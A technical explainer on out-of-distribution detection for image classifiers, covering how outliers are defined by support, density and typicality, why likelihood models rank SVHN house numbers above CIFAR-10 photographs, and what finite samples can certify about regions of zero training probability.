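# Zero-inlier spaces: building outlier distributions that cannot overlap the training distribution

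## What it means to lie outside a training distribution

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the ones a system learned from. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object will put a photograph of anything else into one of the same ten, often with high confidence. A detector running beside the classifier can flag such a photograph before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. A popular test uses two public collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. Researchers train the detector on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and then run it on CIFAR-10 photographs it has not seen, mixed with pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The detector should flag the house numbers and accept the CIFAR-10 photographs.

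The test depends on the assumption that no house number could have appeared as a CIFAR-10 photograph. More precisely, house numbers must have zero probability under the *training distribution*, the probability distribution that researchers assume produced the training examples. If the assumption is false, a detector may be scored as wrong for correctly classifying a supposed outlier as an inlier.

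A *zero-inlier space* is a region to which the training distribution assigns zero probability, though the term is not standard. An *outlier distribution* is a distribution built to produce outliers for testing or training a detector. If it draws only from a zero-inlier space, no input can come from both distributions, and the two have *disjoint supports*. If it also draws from outside that space, its *contamination* is the share of its supposed outliers that are actually inliers.

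### Density and support

A 32-by-32 image with three colour values per pixel is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. A probability density p assigns each point x a non-negative number, and the probability of a region is the integral of p over that region. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1, and any single point has probability zero however high the density is there.

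The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the set of points where p(x) > 0. An *inlier* lies inside the training distribution's support, and an *outlier* is an input with "no possibility of being generated" by that distribution. Probability textbooks often define the support instead as the smallest closed set that has probability one, where "closed" means that the set includes its own boundary.

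The two versions differ at the boundary. For example, if the density is 2x on the numbers from 0 to 1, it is zero at x = 0, so the first version excludes that point. The closed version includes it because every interval around 0, however short, has positive probability. Usually the boundary has no volume and the difference is harmless, but it can be large. Suppose every fraction between 0 and 1 is surrounded by a tiny open interval, with lengths that total less than a half, and the probability is spread evenly over those intervals. The closed support is then the whole interval from 0 to 1, although more than half of it has probability zero.

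The closed version has one practical advantage. Under a continuous distribution, any finite set of points has probability zero, including the training examples, so "probability zero" is too weak a test of being outside. A builder of outliers therefore wants an open region, one with some room around each of its points, because such a region has probability zero exactly when it does not overlap the closed support.

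### Scoring a detector and training one on outliers

A *detector* is a function that scores how likely an input is to be an outlier. Whoever deploys it picks a threshold and rejects every input that scores above it. Papers often report two summary figures for a detector. *AUROC* is the probability that it scores a random outlier higher than a random inlier. A detector that ranks at random gets 0.5, a perfect one gets 1, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is reversed. *FPR95* is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers. For example, if the inliers are 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and the outliers are pictures of house numbers, FPR95 is the share of house numbers accepted when the threshold accepts 9,500 of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

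Some papers compute FPR95 with outliers, rather than inliers, as the positive class. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), for example, FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

That paper introduced *outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to give unconfident predictions on a supplied set of outliers. Write f(x) for the classifier's list of class probabilities, with f_y(x) the probability of the correct class y. Training minimises

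E[ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E[ H(U; f(x′)) ]

where x runs over training examples and x′ over the supplied outliers. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, U gives each of the k classes probability 1/k, and H is the cross-entropy, −(1/k) times the sum of the log class probabilities. It is smallest when the classifier spreads its prediction evenly, at log k, or about 2.3 for ten classes. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The detector then uses the highest class probability as its score, and the lower that is, the more outlying the input.

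For CIFAR-10, the supplied outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures scraped from the web. When tested on outliers from SVHN, which was not used in training, outlier exposure raised AUROC from 91.8% to 98.4% and cut false alarms, on the paper's own version of FPR95, from 28.8% to 4.8%. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead used images distorted with noise as the training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

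Inliers can get into an outlier set when it shares a source with the training set. As Wang, Dai and colleagues note in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), CIFAR-10 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues used that collection as their outlier set after removing every image that appears in the CIFAR sets, but this left other dogs and lorries that might just as well have ended up in CIFAR-10. Although whatever contamination remained did not prevent a large gain, nobody could certify that the set was free of inliers.

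### Four definitions of an outlier

Out-of-distribution inputs have no universal mathematical definition, as D'Angelo and Henning point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), and detection methods often assume their own definition without stating it. Four definitions are the most common.

If outliers are defined as points outside the support of the training distribution, perfect detection is possible in principle. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows that when the supports are disjoint, the true training density is zero at every outlier and positive at every inlier, so using it as the detector gives an AUROC of exactly 1. The paper also proves that if an outlier distribution has any positive probability of landing in the training support, every test errs with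 positive probability, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution.

A simple case shows the size of that error. Suppose a share c of the outliers comes from the training distribution and the rest lies wholly outside it. The best possible detector ranks the genuine outliers perfectly and does no better than chance on the others, so its AUROC is 1 − c/2. Contamination of 10% caps AUROC at 0.95 and keeps FPR95 at 9.5% or above. Contamination of 1% lowers the maximum AUROC by 0.005. Seven of the detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 against SVHN scored between 0.989 and 0.998, so a 0.005 change would be as large as many of the differences between them.

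One definition calls an input x an outlier when its density under the training distribution is at or below a threshold, p(x) ≤ η, with η often set so that the inliers hold 95% of the probability. This matches the everyday sense of an outlier as something rare, and it still applies when the distribution can produce any input. The region above the threshold also has the smallest volume of any region containing the same probability.

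A density cutoff that keeps 95% of the training distribution labels one genuine training example in twenty an outlier by construction. Infinitely many other regions would also hold 95%, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) observe in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density cutoff also cannot detect some outlier distributions. Zhang and colleagues draw points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever a point lands in the second or fourth quadrant. The new points fill only two of the four quadrants, but their densities under the original Gaussian follow the same distribution as those of the original points, so a density score does no better than chance. They also prove more generally that every single-input test is powerless against some alternative distribution. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore has to specify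 which outliers it works against.

**Outside the typical set.** In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be one that never occurs. If 3,072 values are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the resulting vector's distance from the origin will almost always be close to √3072, or about 55. The density is highest at the origin, where it exceeds that of a usual draw by a factor of about e^1536, but no sample will ever land near there. A density threshold would therefore accept an input at the origin as the best possible inlier. The typical set, a concept from information theory, excludes this point. It contains the sequences of N independent draws whose average log-density is within some small ε of its expected value, and for large N it includes nearly all drawn sequences.

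The definition concerns sequences, but a detector usually has to judge a single input. One can treat the input's 3,072 values as the sequence, but the guarantee then depends on structure that images may lack. Wang and colleagues know of concentration results only for log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes. These classes exclude many distributions that occur in practice.

Zhang and colleagues add that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads, so the all-heads sequence is not among them. But all heads is about 850 billion times more probable than any one given sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, and there is no clear reason why the replaced sequence should now count as an outlier.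 This objection is stronger against the typical set as a definition than against typicality as a practical score.

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) defines an outlier as an input whose true label is not among the training labels. The reason is safety, since a classifier's prediction for such an input is always wrong and no one should act on it. Outliers under this definition can look almost exactly like the training data. For example, if a facial expression classifier is trained without the label "afraid", a picture of a frightened person is an outlier even if the training data includes pictures of the same person looking happy.

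Yang and colleagues tested this by holding out a quarter of the classes in such a collection. A classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of 70.8%. Six methods that learned from the images without labels scored between 46.1% and 55.3%, which is roughly chance.

An image can lie outside the training labels but inside the training distribution's support, or the other way round. A training distribution may well produce an image of a rare class that the training sample missed, and Yang and colleagues prove that a finite random sample always leaves some chance of this. Conversely, a child's drawing of a lorry fits a CIFAR-10 label but is unlikely to come from a process that yields photographs. Real test sets contain images whose status as outliers depends on which definition the compiler had in mind.

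### What a change of coordinates does to density

Density thresholds have a more fundamental problem than the arbitrary 5%. Le Lan and Dinh observe that the same object can be described by different sets of numbers. An image can be a grid of pixel values, a JPEG file or a list of features from a neural network, and if the conversion is reversible, no information is lost. They propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object counts as an outlier should not change under any continuous, invertible change of description. Density thresholds violate this principle because density measures probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates can stretch some volumes and squeeze others.

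Suppose a waiting time x has density e^(−x) for x > 0 and zero for x < 0. With a density threshold of about 0.05, which keeps 95% of the probability, waits longer than about 3 count as outliers. A wait of 10 is an outlier by this threshold, but its density is still positive, at 0.000045.

We now map the variable through its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than x. Here that is u = 1 − e^(−x) for positive x, and we set u = x for negative x to keep the map invertible. The density in the new coordinate equals the old density divided by the slope of the map. For positive x the slope is e^(−x), the same as the density, so the new density is e^(−x) / e^(−x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The wait of 10 maps to u = 0.99995, where the density is 1, the same as for any other wait. Any density threshold therefore accepts all waits or none. The typical-set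 test also fails, because the log-density is zero for every wait and so always equals its average.

Points outside the support stay outside it after the transformation. The positive numbers become the interval from 0 to 1, and a wait of −1, which was impossible before, stays at −1, where the density is still zero.

The same trick works in many dimensions. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement transforms each coordinate by its cumulative distribution given the coordinates before it, which produces a uniform density on a cube. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density. They show that in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

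The paper concedes that nobody scrambles pixels to defeat a detector, but it points out that cameras, film and downsampling also apply transformations, which no one chose with outliers in mind. Its example, in ordinary colour values, is an image of 15,625 pixels in which nearly all are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The blacks spread over a cube of colours a thousand times larger than the cube of whites, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold does not flag the white pixels, which any viewer would pick out, and flags a particular dark grey instead.

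Yoon and colleagues cite this result as a reason to prefer the support definition. Setting the threshold η to zero turns the density definition into the support definition, and only that case is invariant to changes of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that a point outside the support stays outside under any such transformation, so no change of coordinates can rank it above an inlier.

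Another way to get invariance is to score inputs by the ratio of two densities, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. But the second density has to describe how outliers are distributed, so this method also requires specifying an outlier distribution.

### Gaussian tails and pixel noise

The support definition is invariant, but it can count extremely improbable values as inliers. A Gaussian density, for example, is positive at every real number. Ten standard deviations from the mean, the density is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at its peak, and the probability of drawing a value at least that far out is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Such a value is still an inlier under the support definition, because every interval has positive probability and the support is therefore the whole real line. This leaves no open region to serve as zero-inlier space.

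Images have the same problem because of sensor noise. Le Lan and Dinh note that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the pixels makes the density positive everywhere in pixel space, so the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap completely. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and an SVHN image differs from some CIFAR-10 photograph by a root mean square of 0.2 per pixel. The density of the noise around that photograph is e^614,400 times lower at the SVHN image than at its peak. This is zero for practical purposes, but it is still positive, so the SVHN image lies within the support of the noisy CIFAR-10 distribution. Rounding to the 256 levels of a stored image does not remove the overlap, since every possible image keeps some positive probability.

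Without the noise, the definition has the opposite problem when applied literally to pixels, because it puts nearly everything outside the distribution instead of nothing. If clean photographs occupy a thin surface in pixel space, a minor corruption is likely to push an image off it, as D'Angelo and Henning remark. A photograph of a dog with one faint speck would then be as much an outlier as a picture of a house number.

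One way to define the support of a training distribution is by what its images show, without reference to their exact pixel values. Zhang and colleagues do this when they argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution "even given infinite samples". Yoon and colleagues likewise rely on human prior knowledge to decide which test sets count as outliers. Their image generator sometimes produced noise instead of a picture, and they kept the noise in the test because a person can tell that it isn't a CIFAR-10 photograph.

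The other way is to restrict the support by assumption. If noise can never exceed a fixed bound, it widens the support by at most that bound, which leaves space outside it. Both ways restore a zero-inlier space, but neither follows from the training data, so a guarantee of disjoint supports is only as reliable as the judgement or bound behind it.

### Why likelihood models scored house numbers above photographs

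The choice of definition became disputed when models that estimate p directly failed the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test. These models are trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and assign any image a likelihood, which is its estimated density or probability. A low likelihood should mark an outlier. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that SVHN's house numbers received *higher* likelihoods than the photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues observed the same. The table gives AUROC against SVHN for several scores. Glow is a model built from invertible layers, and PixelCNN++ predicts an image one pixel at a time.

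| Score | AUROC | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Glow | 0.069 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | 0.076 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | Wang and colleagues |
| Likelihood, a single multivariate Gaussian | 0.02 | Wang and colleagues |
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ after outlier exposure | 0.758 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
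| Classifier confidence after outlier exposure | 0.997 | Yoon and colleagues |

An AUROC of 0.069 means that in 93 pairs out of 100 the model gave the house number the higher likelihood.

One explanation is that the distributions overlap, and house numbers lie in a dense part of the CIFAR-10 distribution with so little volume that samples never come from it, like the origin in the Gaussian example. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument. When they flagged images with unusually high or low likelihood, AUROC for PixelCNN++ rose from 0.16 to 0.69, and a test for leftover correlation between pixels raised it to 0.83. The models evidently capture usable information about house numbers that a one-sided threshold discards. Wang and colleagues also stress that a plain Gaussian fails in the same way, which suggests that the problem is not specific to deep networks.

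That last piece of evidence doesn't favour either explanation. A Gaussian's likelihood depends only on the scaled distance from its centre, so a score of 0.02 means that house numbers are closer to the average CIFAR-10 photograph than most CIFAR-10 photographs are. But a single Gaussian is a crude model of photographs, and we would expect it to fail under either explanation.

Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error. They hold that the true density at a house number is zero and that the models wrongly put some there. A model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate a house number, but they show that even a small error can rank outliers above inliers. Suppose the training distribution is uniform over a million items, the outliers are 10,000 other items, and a model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second. Each training item now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, and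 each outlier has 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, which is higher. Every outlier outranks every inlier, so AUROC is zero. Yet the average negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With only 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the fit changes in the fourth decimal place.

This explains the real case only if house numbers occupy far less volume than photographs. That is plausible because there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than with smooth colour, but nobody has measured it. The effect of outlier exposure on PixelCNN++ is also consistent with this explanation. Further training against other images raised the model's AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, so the same kind of network can represent a better solution than ordinary training finds.

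Their other arguments against overlap rest on its consequences. If supports overlap, perfect detection is impossible, and a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating a trained Glow model as the truth and fitting a second, worse Glow to 40,000 samples from it. With photographs of celebrities as the outliers, the true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the worse one 0.98. These consequences are awkward, but they don't refute overlap, and the experiment shows that the second one occurs.

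The near-perfect detectors limit the possible overlap a little. If a share c of house-number images were distributed exactly like CIFAR-10 photographs, no detector could score above 1 − c/2. The best detector in the tests by Yoon and colleagues scored 0.998, so c is at most about 0.4%. House-number images could still lie in a region that has a tiny but positive probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution, which is the kind of overlap the typicality argument needs.

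Deciding between the two explanations would require the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs at an image of a house number, which nobody knows. Wang and colleagues built an artificial case in which the true density was known. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, drew 80,000 samples from it, and made outliers to which it assigns unusually high density. Two models fitted to the samples, PixelCNN++ and a high-capacity energy-based model, correctly assigned the outliers higher density than the inliers, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the true density did. The experiment supports the view that estimation error is a real hazard away from the data, but it does not show that the true density of real outliers is low. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the disjointness of CIFAR-10 and SVHN a reasonable but untestable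 assumption, and Le Lan and Dinh advise some scepticism about it.

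## What a finite sample can and cannot prove about the outside

Suppose a researcher chooses a region of image space before looking at any training data, and none of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs falls in it. If the region has probability p, each photograph misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^50,000. This is less than 5% for any p above about 0.00006, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than that.

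For n training points, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. If a complication has not occurred in 300 operations, its true rate could still be 1%.

More data lower the bound, but never to zero. A region with a probability of 0.00006 would receive 60 of every million inliers, so it is not a zero-inlier space. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion photographs.

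### Regions chosen after looking at the data

The 3/n bound holds only for a region that the researcher fixed before seeing the sample. Afterward, anyone can construct a region that contains no training points by removing those points from the whole space, and under a continuous distribution that region has probability 1.

Less extreme choices fail too. If we draw 50,000 points uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick the widest gap between neighbours, the gap contains no points, but its average length, and so its probability, is about 0.00023, almost four times the bound. Anyone who looks at a training set and puts outliers where it has no examples is also picking a region because it is empty in the sample.

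One remedy is to choose the region with the training set and then check it against fresh examples. If none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs fell in the region, the bound would be 0.0003. Another is to list the candidate regions beforehand and accept a looser bound in exchange for choosing among them. With K candidates, the bound rises from ln(20)/n to ln(20K)/n, which is about 0.00034 for a million candidates and 50,000 photographs.

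Even an infinite family of regions can have such a bound if the regions are simple enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses one for half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat cut. With high probability, every half-space with probability above C·d·log(n)/n contains a training point, where d is the number of dimensions and C depends on the confidence level. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, d·log(n)/n is 0.66, so even if C were 1, the bound would allow a half-space with no training points to hold almost two thirds of the probability.

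### A second distribution too rare to see

No other method can bring the bound to zero. Suppose a training distribution P gives some region probability zero, and a second distribution Q draws only from that region. A mixture of the two draws from Q with probability 0.0000002 and from P otherwise. The chance that 50,000 draws from the mixture all come from P is (1 − 0.0000002)^50,000, or about 99%. When that happens, the sample has the same distribution as one drawn from P alone.

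Suppose a test on the sample can return the result that the region has probability zero. This result is false under the mixture, so we require that the test return it at most 5% of the time in that case. If the test returns it with probability a under P, it returns it with probability at least 0.99a under the mixture, so a can be at most 5.05%. The test therefore rarely returns this result, even when it is correct. A larger sample doesn't help, because a mixture with a smaller weight on Q would be just as hard to distinguish from P.

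The hidden part can still matter in use. A system that processed a billion inputs from this mixture would receive about 200 from Q.

Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) shows the same asymmetry for many other properties of an unknown density. His example is the number of modes, or peaks. Data can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth may be too small to show up.

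Donoho's procedure first collects all the distributions close enough to the sample to be plausible at the 95% level. The smallest number of peaks in any of them is a lower bound on the true number, since the collection contains the true distribution with 95% probability. There is no upper bound, because the collection always includes distributions with more peaks. For the support, one training point in an open region shows that the region has positive probability, but no number of points elsewhere shows that it has zero probability. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* cites Donoho for a similar limit on estimating arbitrary curves, and concludes that one has to restrict the curve first, for example by assuming it is smooth.

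The impossibility depends on the definition of testability. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that a property can be testable under one definition and untestable under another. They show that having a single peak is testable if the test only has to stop making mistakes at some point as the sample grows. Zero probability is also testable in this sense, using a test that outputs "zero" until a training point lands in the region and "positive" from then on. If the probability is positive, such a point will eventually arrive. But someone with 50,000 photographs, none of them in the region, can't tell whether a later one will land there.

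### Estimating the support

Statisticians who estimate a distribution's support from a sample avoid the mixture argument by making assumptions about the distribution. In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed estimating the support as the union of balls centered on the training points. If the balls are large enough to fill the gaps between training points, everything outside them looks like zero-inlier space.

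How large they must be depends on a property called standardness, which Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, review. A distribution is standard with constant δ if every sufficiently small ball centred on a point of the support has probability at least δ times the ball's volume. This excludes sharp spikes in the support and places where the density fades to nothing. The radius should then be larger than

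[ 2 log(n) / (n · δ · ω_d) ]^(1/d)

where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If the practitioner's value of δ is too low, the balls are needlessly large. If it is too high, they may leave holes inside the support, and an outlier placed in such a hole is really an inlier.

An assumption of this kind can let us infer that a probability is zero from evidence that it is small. Suppose every ball of a certain radius around a point of the support has probability at least 0.0001. If a point x, chosen in advance, were in the support, 50,000 draws would all miss the ball around it with probability at most 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. An empty ball is then strong evidence that x lies outside the support. The mixture in the previous argument violates the assumption, because a ball inside the hidden region has probability at most 0.0000002.

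However, Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no finite sample can determine whether a distribution is standard, so this must be assumed. If the distribution is standard, the best value of δ can be estimated more accurately as the sample grows, but that is no use to someone who doesn't know whether the condition holds.

Image data also have too many dimensions for this method. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a result that, under geometric conditions, the error of the union of balls shrinks like (log(n)/n)^(1/d) for n points in d dimensions. The error is measured by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. For 50,000 points, leaving out the constant, the expression is 0.015 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.997 in 3,072.

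For a uniform distribution on a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the formula gives a radius of about 27, but two random points in the cube are typically only about 23 apart. A ball of that radius around a single training point would cover almost the whole cube, so the method would leave almost nothing outside. Photographs are far from uniform, and the problem is milder if they lie near a surface with few dimensions, but then whoever builds the outliers has to know something about that surface.

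*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, addresses an easier problem. Its method looks for a simple region where the probability that a new draw from the training distribution lands outside is at most a chosen value between 0 and 1. It fits a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside. As with a density cutoff, some inliers may fall outside the region, so despite the paper's title, the outside need not be a zero-inlier space.

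Even an excellent estimate of the support can be a poor guide to where outliers can safely be placed. Suppose the support is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The natural estimate is the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) credits Korostelev and Tsybakov with showing that the hull approaches the true support at the best possible rate. But the hull always lies inside the support, so points placed just outside it as outliers may well be inliers.

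### Learning a detector from inliers alone

A detector only has to classify most of its inputs correctly, which doesn't require the exact boundary of the support. Theorists have asked when training examples are enough for this. In their setup, a domain is a pair of distributions, one for inliers and one for outliers. The learner is given a set of possible domains, with no indication of which is real, and examples from only the real domain's inlier distribution. At test time, a share α of the inputs are outliers, and the learner's risk is its error rate on the mixture.

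Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest that its class of classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every possible domain. They show that this requires a "linear condition", under which the lowest achievable risk at outlier share α equals (1 − α) times the lowest risk on inliers plus α times the lowest risk on outliers. In effect, the same classifier must be best, or nearly best, on both inliers and outliers.

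When the two distributions overlap, the condition usually fails. Accepting the shared region works well when outliers are rare, and rejecting it works well when they are common. Training examples carry no information about α, so the algorithm cannot use them to determine which option is better.

Disjoint supports remove this conflict, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection can still be unlearnable. Their theorem applies when every input is rejected by at least one classifier in the class, there is no limit to how many inputs a classifier may accept, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, so the result shows how much it matters that the training data contains no outliers.

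For fully connected neural networks, they find that detection is learnable under disjoint supports if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Stored CIFAR-10 images meet this condition, because each consists of 3,072 values with 256 possible levels. But that allows about 10^7398 different images, and a learner that memorised the inliers would in the worst case need a sample of comparable size. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to common evaluation metrics and again find both impossibility theorems and practical conditions under which learning is possible.

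Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if, for any target error and confidence, one sample size is enough for every possible domain. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops and meets the target, but the number of examples it needs may vary between domains with no common limit. With only non-uniform learnability, nobody can know beforehand whether a given sample, such as 50,000 photographs, is large enough.

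Papers disagree on whether the earlier results concern uniform or non-uniform learnability. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which treats detection as learning from positive examples only, places them closer to non-uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri read Fang and colleagues as studying uniform learnability, which fits the 2022 definition better because the same error rate applies to all domains.

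### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if the learner knows only that the supports are disjoint, detection is not learnable, even non-uniformly. Their proof is close to the mixture argument, except that here the learner cannot tell from the sample that the training distribution's support has a hole.

Suppose the training distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. A second case removes a tiny interval from that range, moves its probability to a distant point, and uses an outlier distribution that always produces one value y inside the gap. A learner that draws M examples will usually see none from such a small interval, so it usually returns the same detector in both cases. To work in the second case, the detector must rarely accept y. But y could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the learner must reject most of that range, and in the first case it then rejects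 most inliers.

The trade-off implies that every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some domain. If half the inputs are outliers, this lower bound is 25%.

The result also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of classifiers is learnable in the supervised setting and contains good enough solutions. The counterexample uses a class with VC dimension 1, about as simple as a class can be.

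### The Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure

Garov and Chaudhuri base their positive results on a detector that never accepts an outlier, which they call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It works as follows:

1. Start with every domain that the assumptions allow.
2. Discard each domain whose inlier support fails to contain all the training points.
3. For each remaining domain, mark the region where its outliers cannot occur, which is everything outside the outlier support.
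4. Accept an input only if it lies in the marked region of every remaining domain.

The real domain always remains after the second step, so the detector never accepts an outlier from that domain, but it may reject many inliers. If the only assumption is that the supports are disjoint, any input other than the training points could be an outlier in some remaining domain, so the detector rejects all such inputs.

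Now suppose the supports are known to be more than 0.1 apart, and the training points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. No outlier can lie within 0.1 of any training point, so the procedure accepts the intervals from 0.1 to 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1.0, and rejects everything else.

The procedure can err only by rejecting inliers, and a learner can measure how often it does so on fresh training examples. The learner can therefore keep drawing examples until the rejection rate is low enough, then stop. If the rejection rate goes to zero in the long run, this stopping rule makes the procedure a non-uniform learner.

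### What further assumptions add

If the inlier and outlier supports are more than a known distance τ apart, the learner can accept every point within τ of a training point without accepting any outliers. With enough training points, the accepted region covers nearly all the inliers, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

A zero-inlier space is not uniformly learnable when the inlier support may have any number of distant parts. Suppose 3N separate regions lie along a line, 2N of them belonging to the inliers and N to the outliers. N examples cover at most N regions, so a learner has to guess about the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the learner's error, averaged over the possible arrangements, cannot go below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2.

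**Boundedness.** Uniform learnability is restored if the diameter of the inlier support (the largest distance between any two of its points) has a known upper limit R. The proof divides the bounded region into cells of diameter τ, so that one training point in a cell is enough to accept the whole cell. It then calculates how many examples are needed to hit every cell with a significant share of the probability. There are fewer than (2√d · R/τ)^d cells. In two dimensions, with R ten times τ, this limit is 800 cells, and about 770,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. In 3,072 dimensions, with the same ratio of R to τ, the limit is about 10^9353 cells.

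When the inlier and outlier supports are disjoint, smoothness in either density can roughly substitute for a gap between them. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ, which limits how fast it can rise. The inlier density is zero at every possible outlier, so if it is smooth, it is at most C·τ^γ within a distance τ of one. The learner can then accept only the cells with enough training points. If the outlier density is smooth instead, the learner can accept every small cell that contains a training point, because few outliers can occur so close to an inlier.

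If the inlier support is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of the training points. This works on a line but can fail badly in two dimensions. For example, if 99% of the probability is spread evenly around the rim of a disc and 1% lies inside, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so it contains at most 1% of the probability. Requiring the inlier distribution to have a density rules this case out, because the rim has no area. But a density can still put nearly all the probability near the corners of a polygon, and the polygon can have any number of corners, so no single sample size is enough for every domain.

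| What the learner knows | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the diameter is also below a known R |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth inlier or outlier density | Yes | Yes, if the diameter is also below a known R |
| Disjoint supports and a convex inlier support, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
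| The same, with an inlier density | Yes | No, even if the diameter is below a known R |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have such favourable properties, which could explain why detectors work better in practice than the impossibility theorems imply. They also note that their theory is about the worst-case domain, whereas nobody chooses benchmark outliers to defeat a particular learner. Neither explanation has been tested on real image data, and judging by the cell counts, these guarantees cannot explain why detectors succeed on photographs.

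### The certified outside

Building outliers requires a region that never contains an inlier, whereas the procedure gives a detector that never accepts an outlier. A reversed version of the procedure provides the required region. The derivation below is original, not a result from Garov and Chaudhuri's paper.

Start with every training distribution that the assumptions allow, and discard those whose support fails to contain all the training points. The *certified outside* is whatever lies outside every remaining support:

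certified outside = the complement of the union of supp(P), over all allowed P whose support contains the sample

If the assumptions are true, the real training distribution is one of those remaining, because its closed support contains every training point with probability 1. The certified outside therefore has zero probability under the training distribution. Unlike the 3/n bound, this guarantee holds even though the sample determines the region. This reasoning cannot certify a larger region, because every point outside that region belongs to at least one support that fits both the sample and the assumptions.

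Without assumptions about the training distribution, a finite sample cannot prove that any point lies outside its support, because any sample is consistent with a distribution whose support is the entire space.

Assuming only that the support is convex doesn't let a finite sample prove that a point lies outside it, because the entire space is convex. Under this assumption, the convex hull of the training points lies inside the support, but the support could extend any distance beyond it. Assuming only that the density is smooth isn't enough either, because a very wide Gaussian is as smooth as we like and has positive density everywhere.

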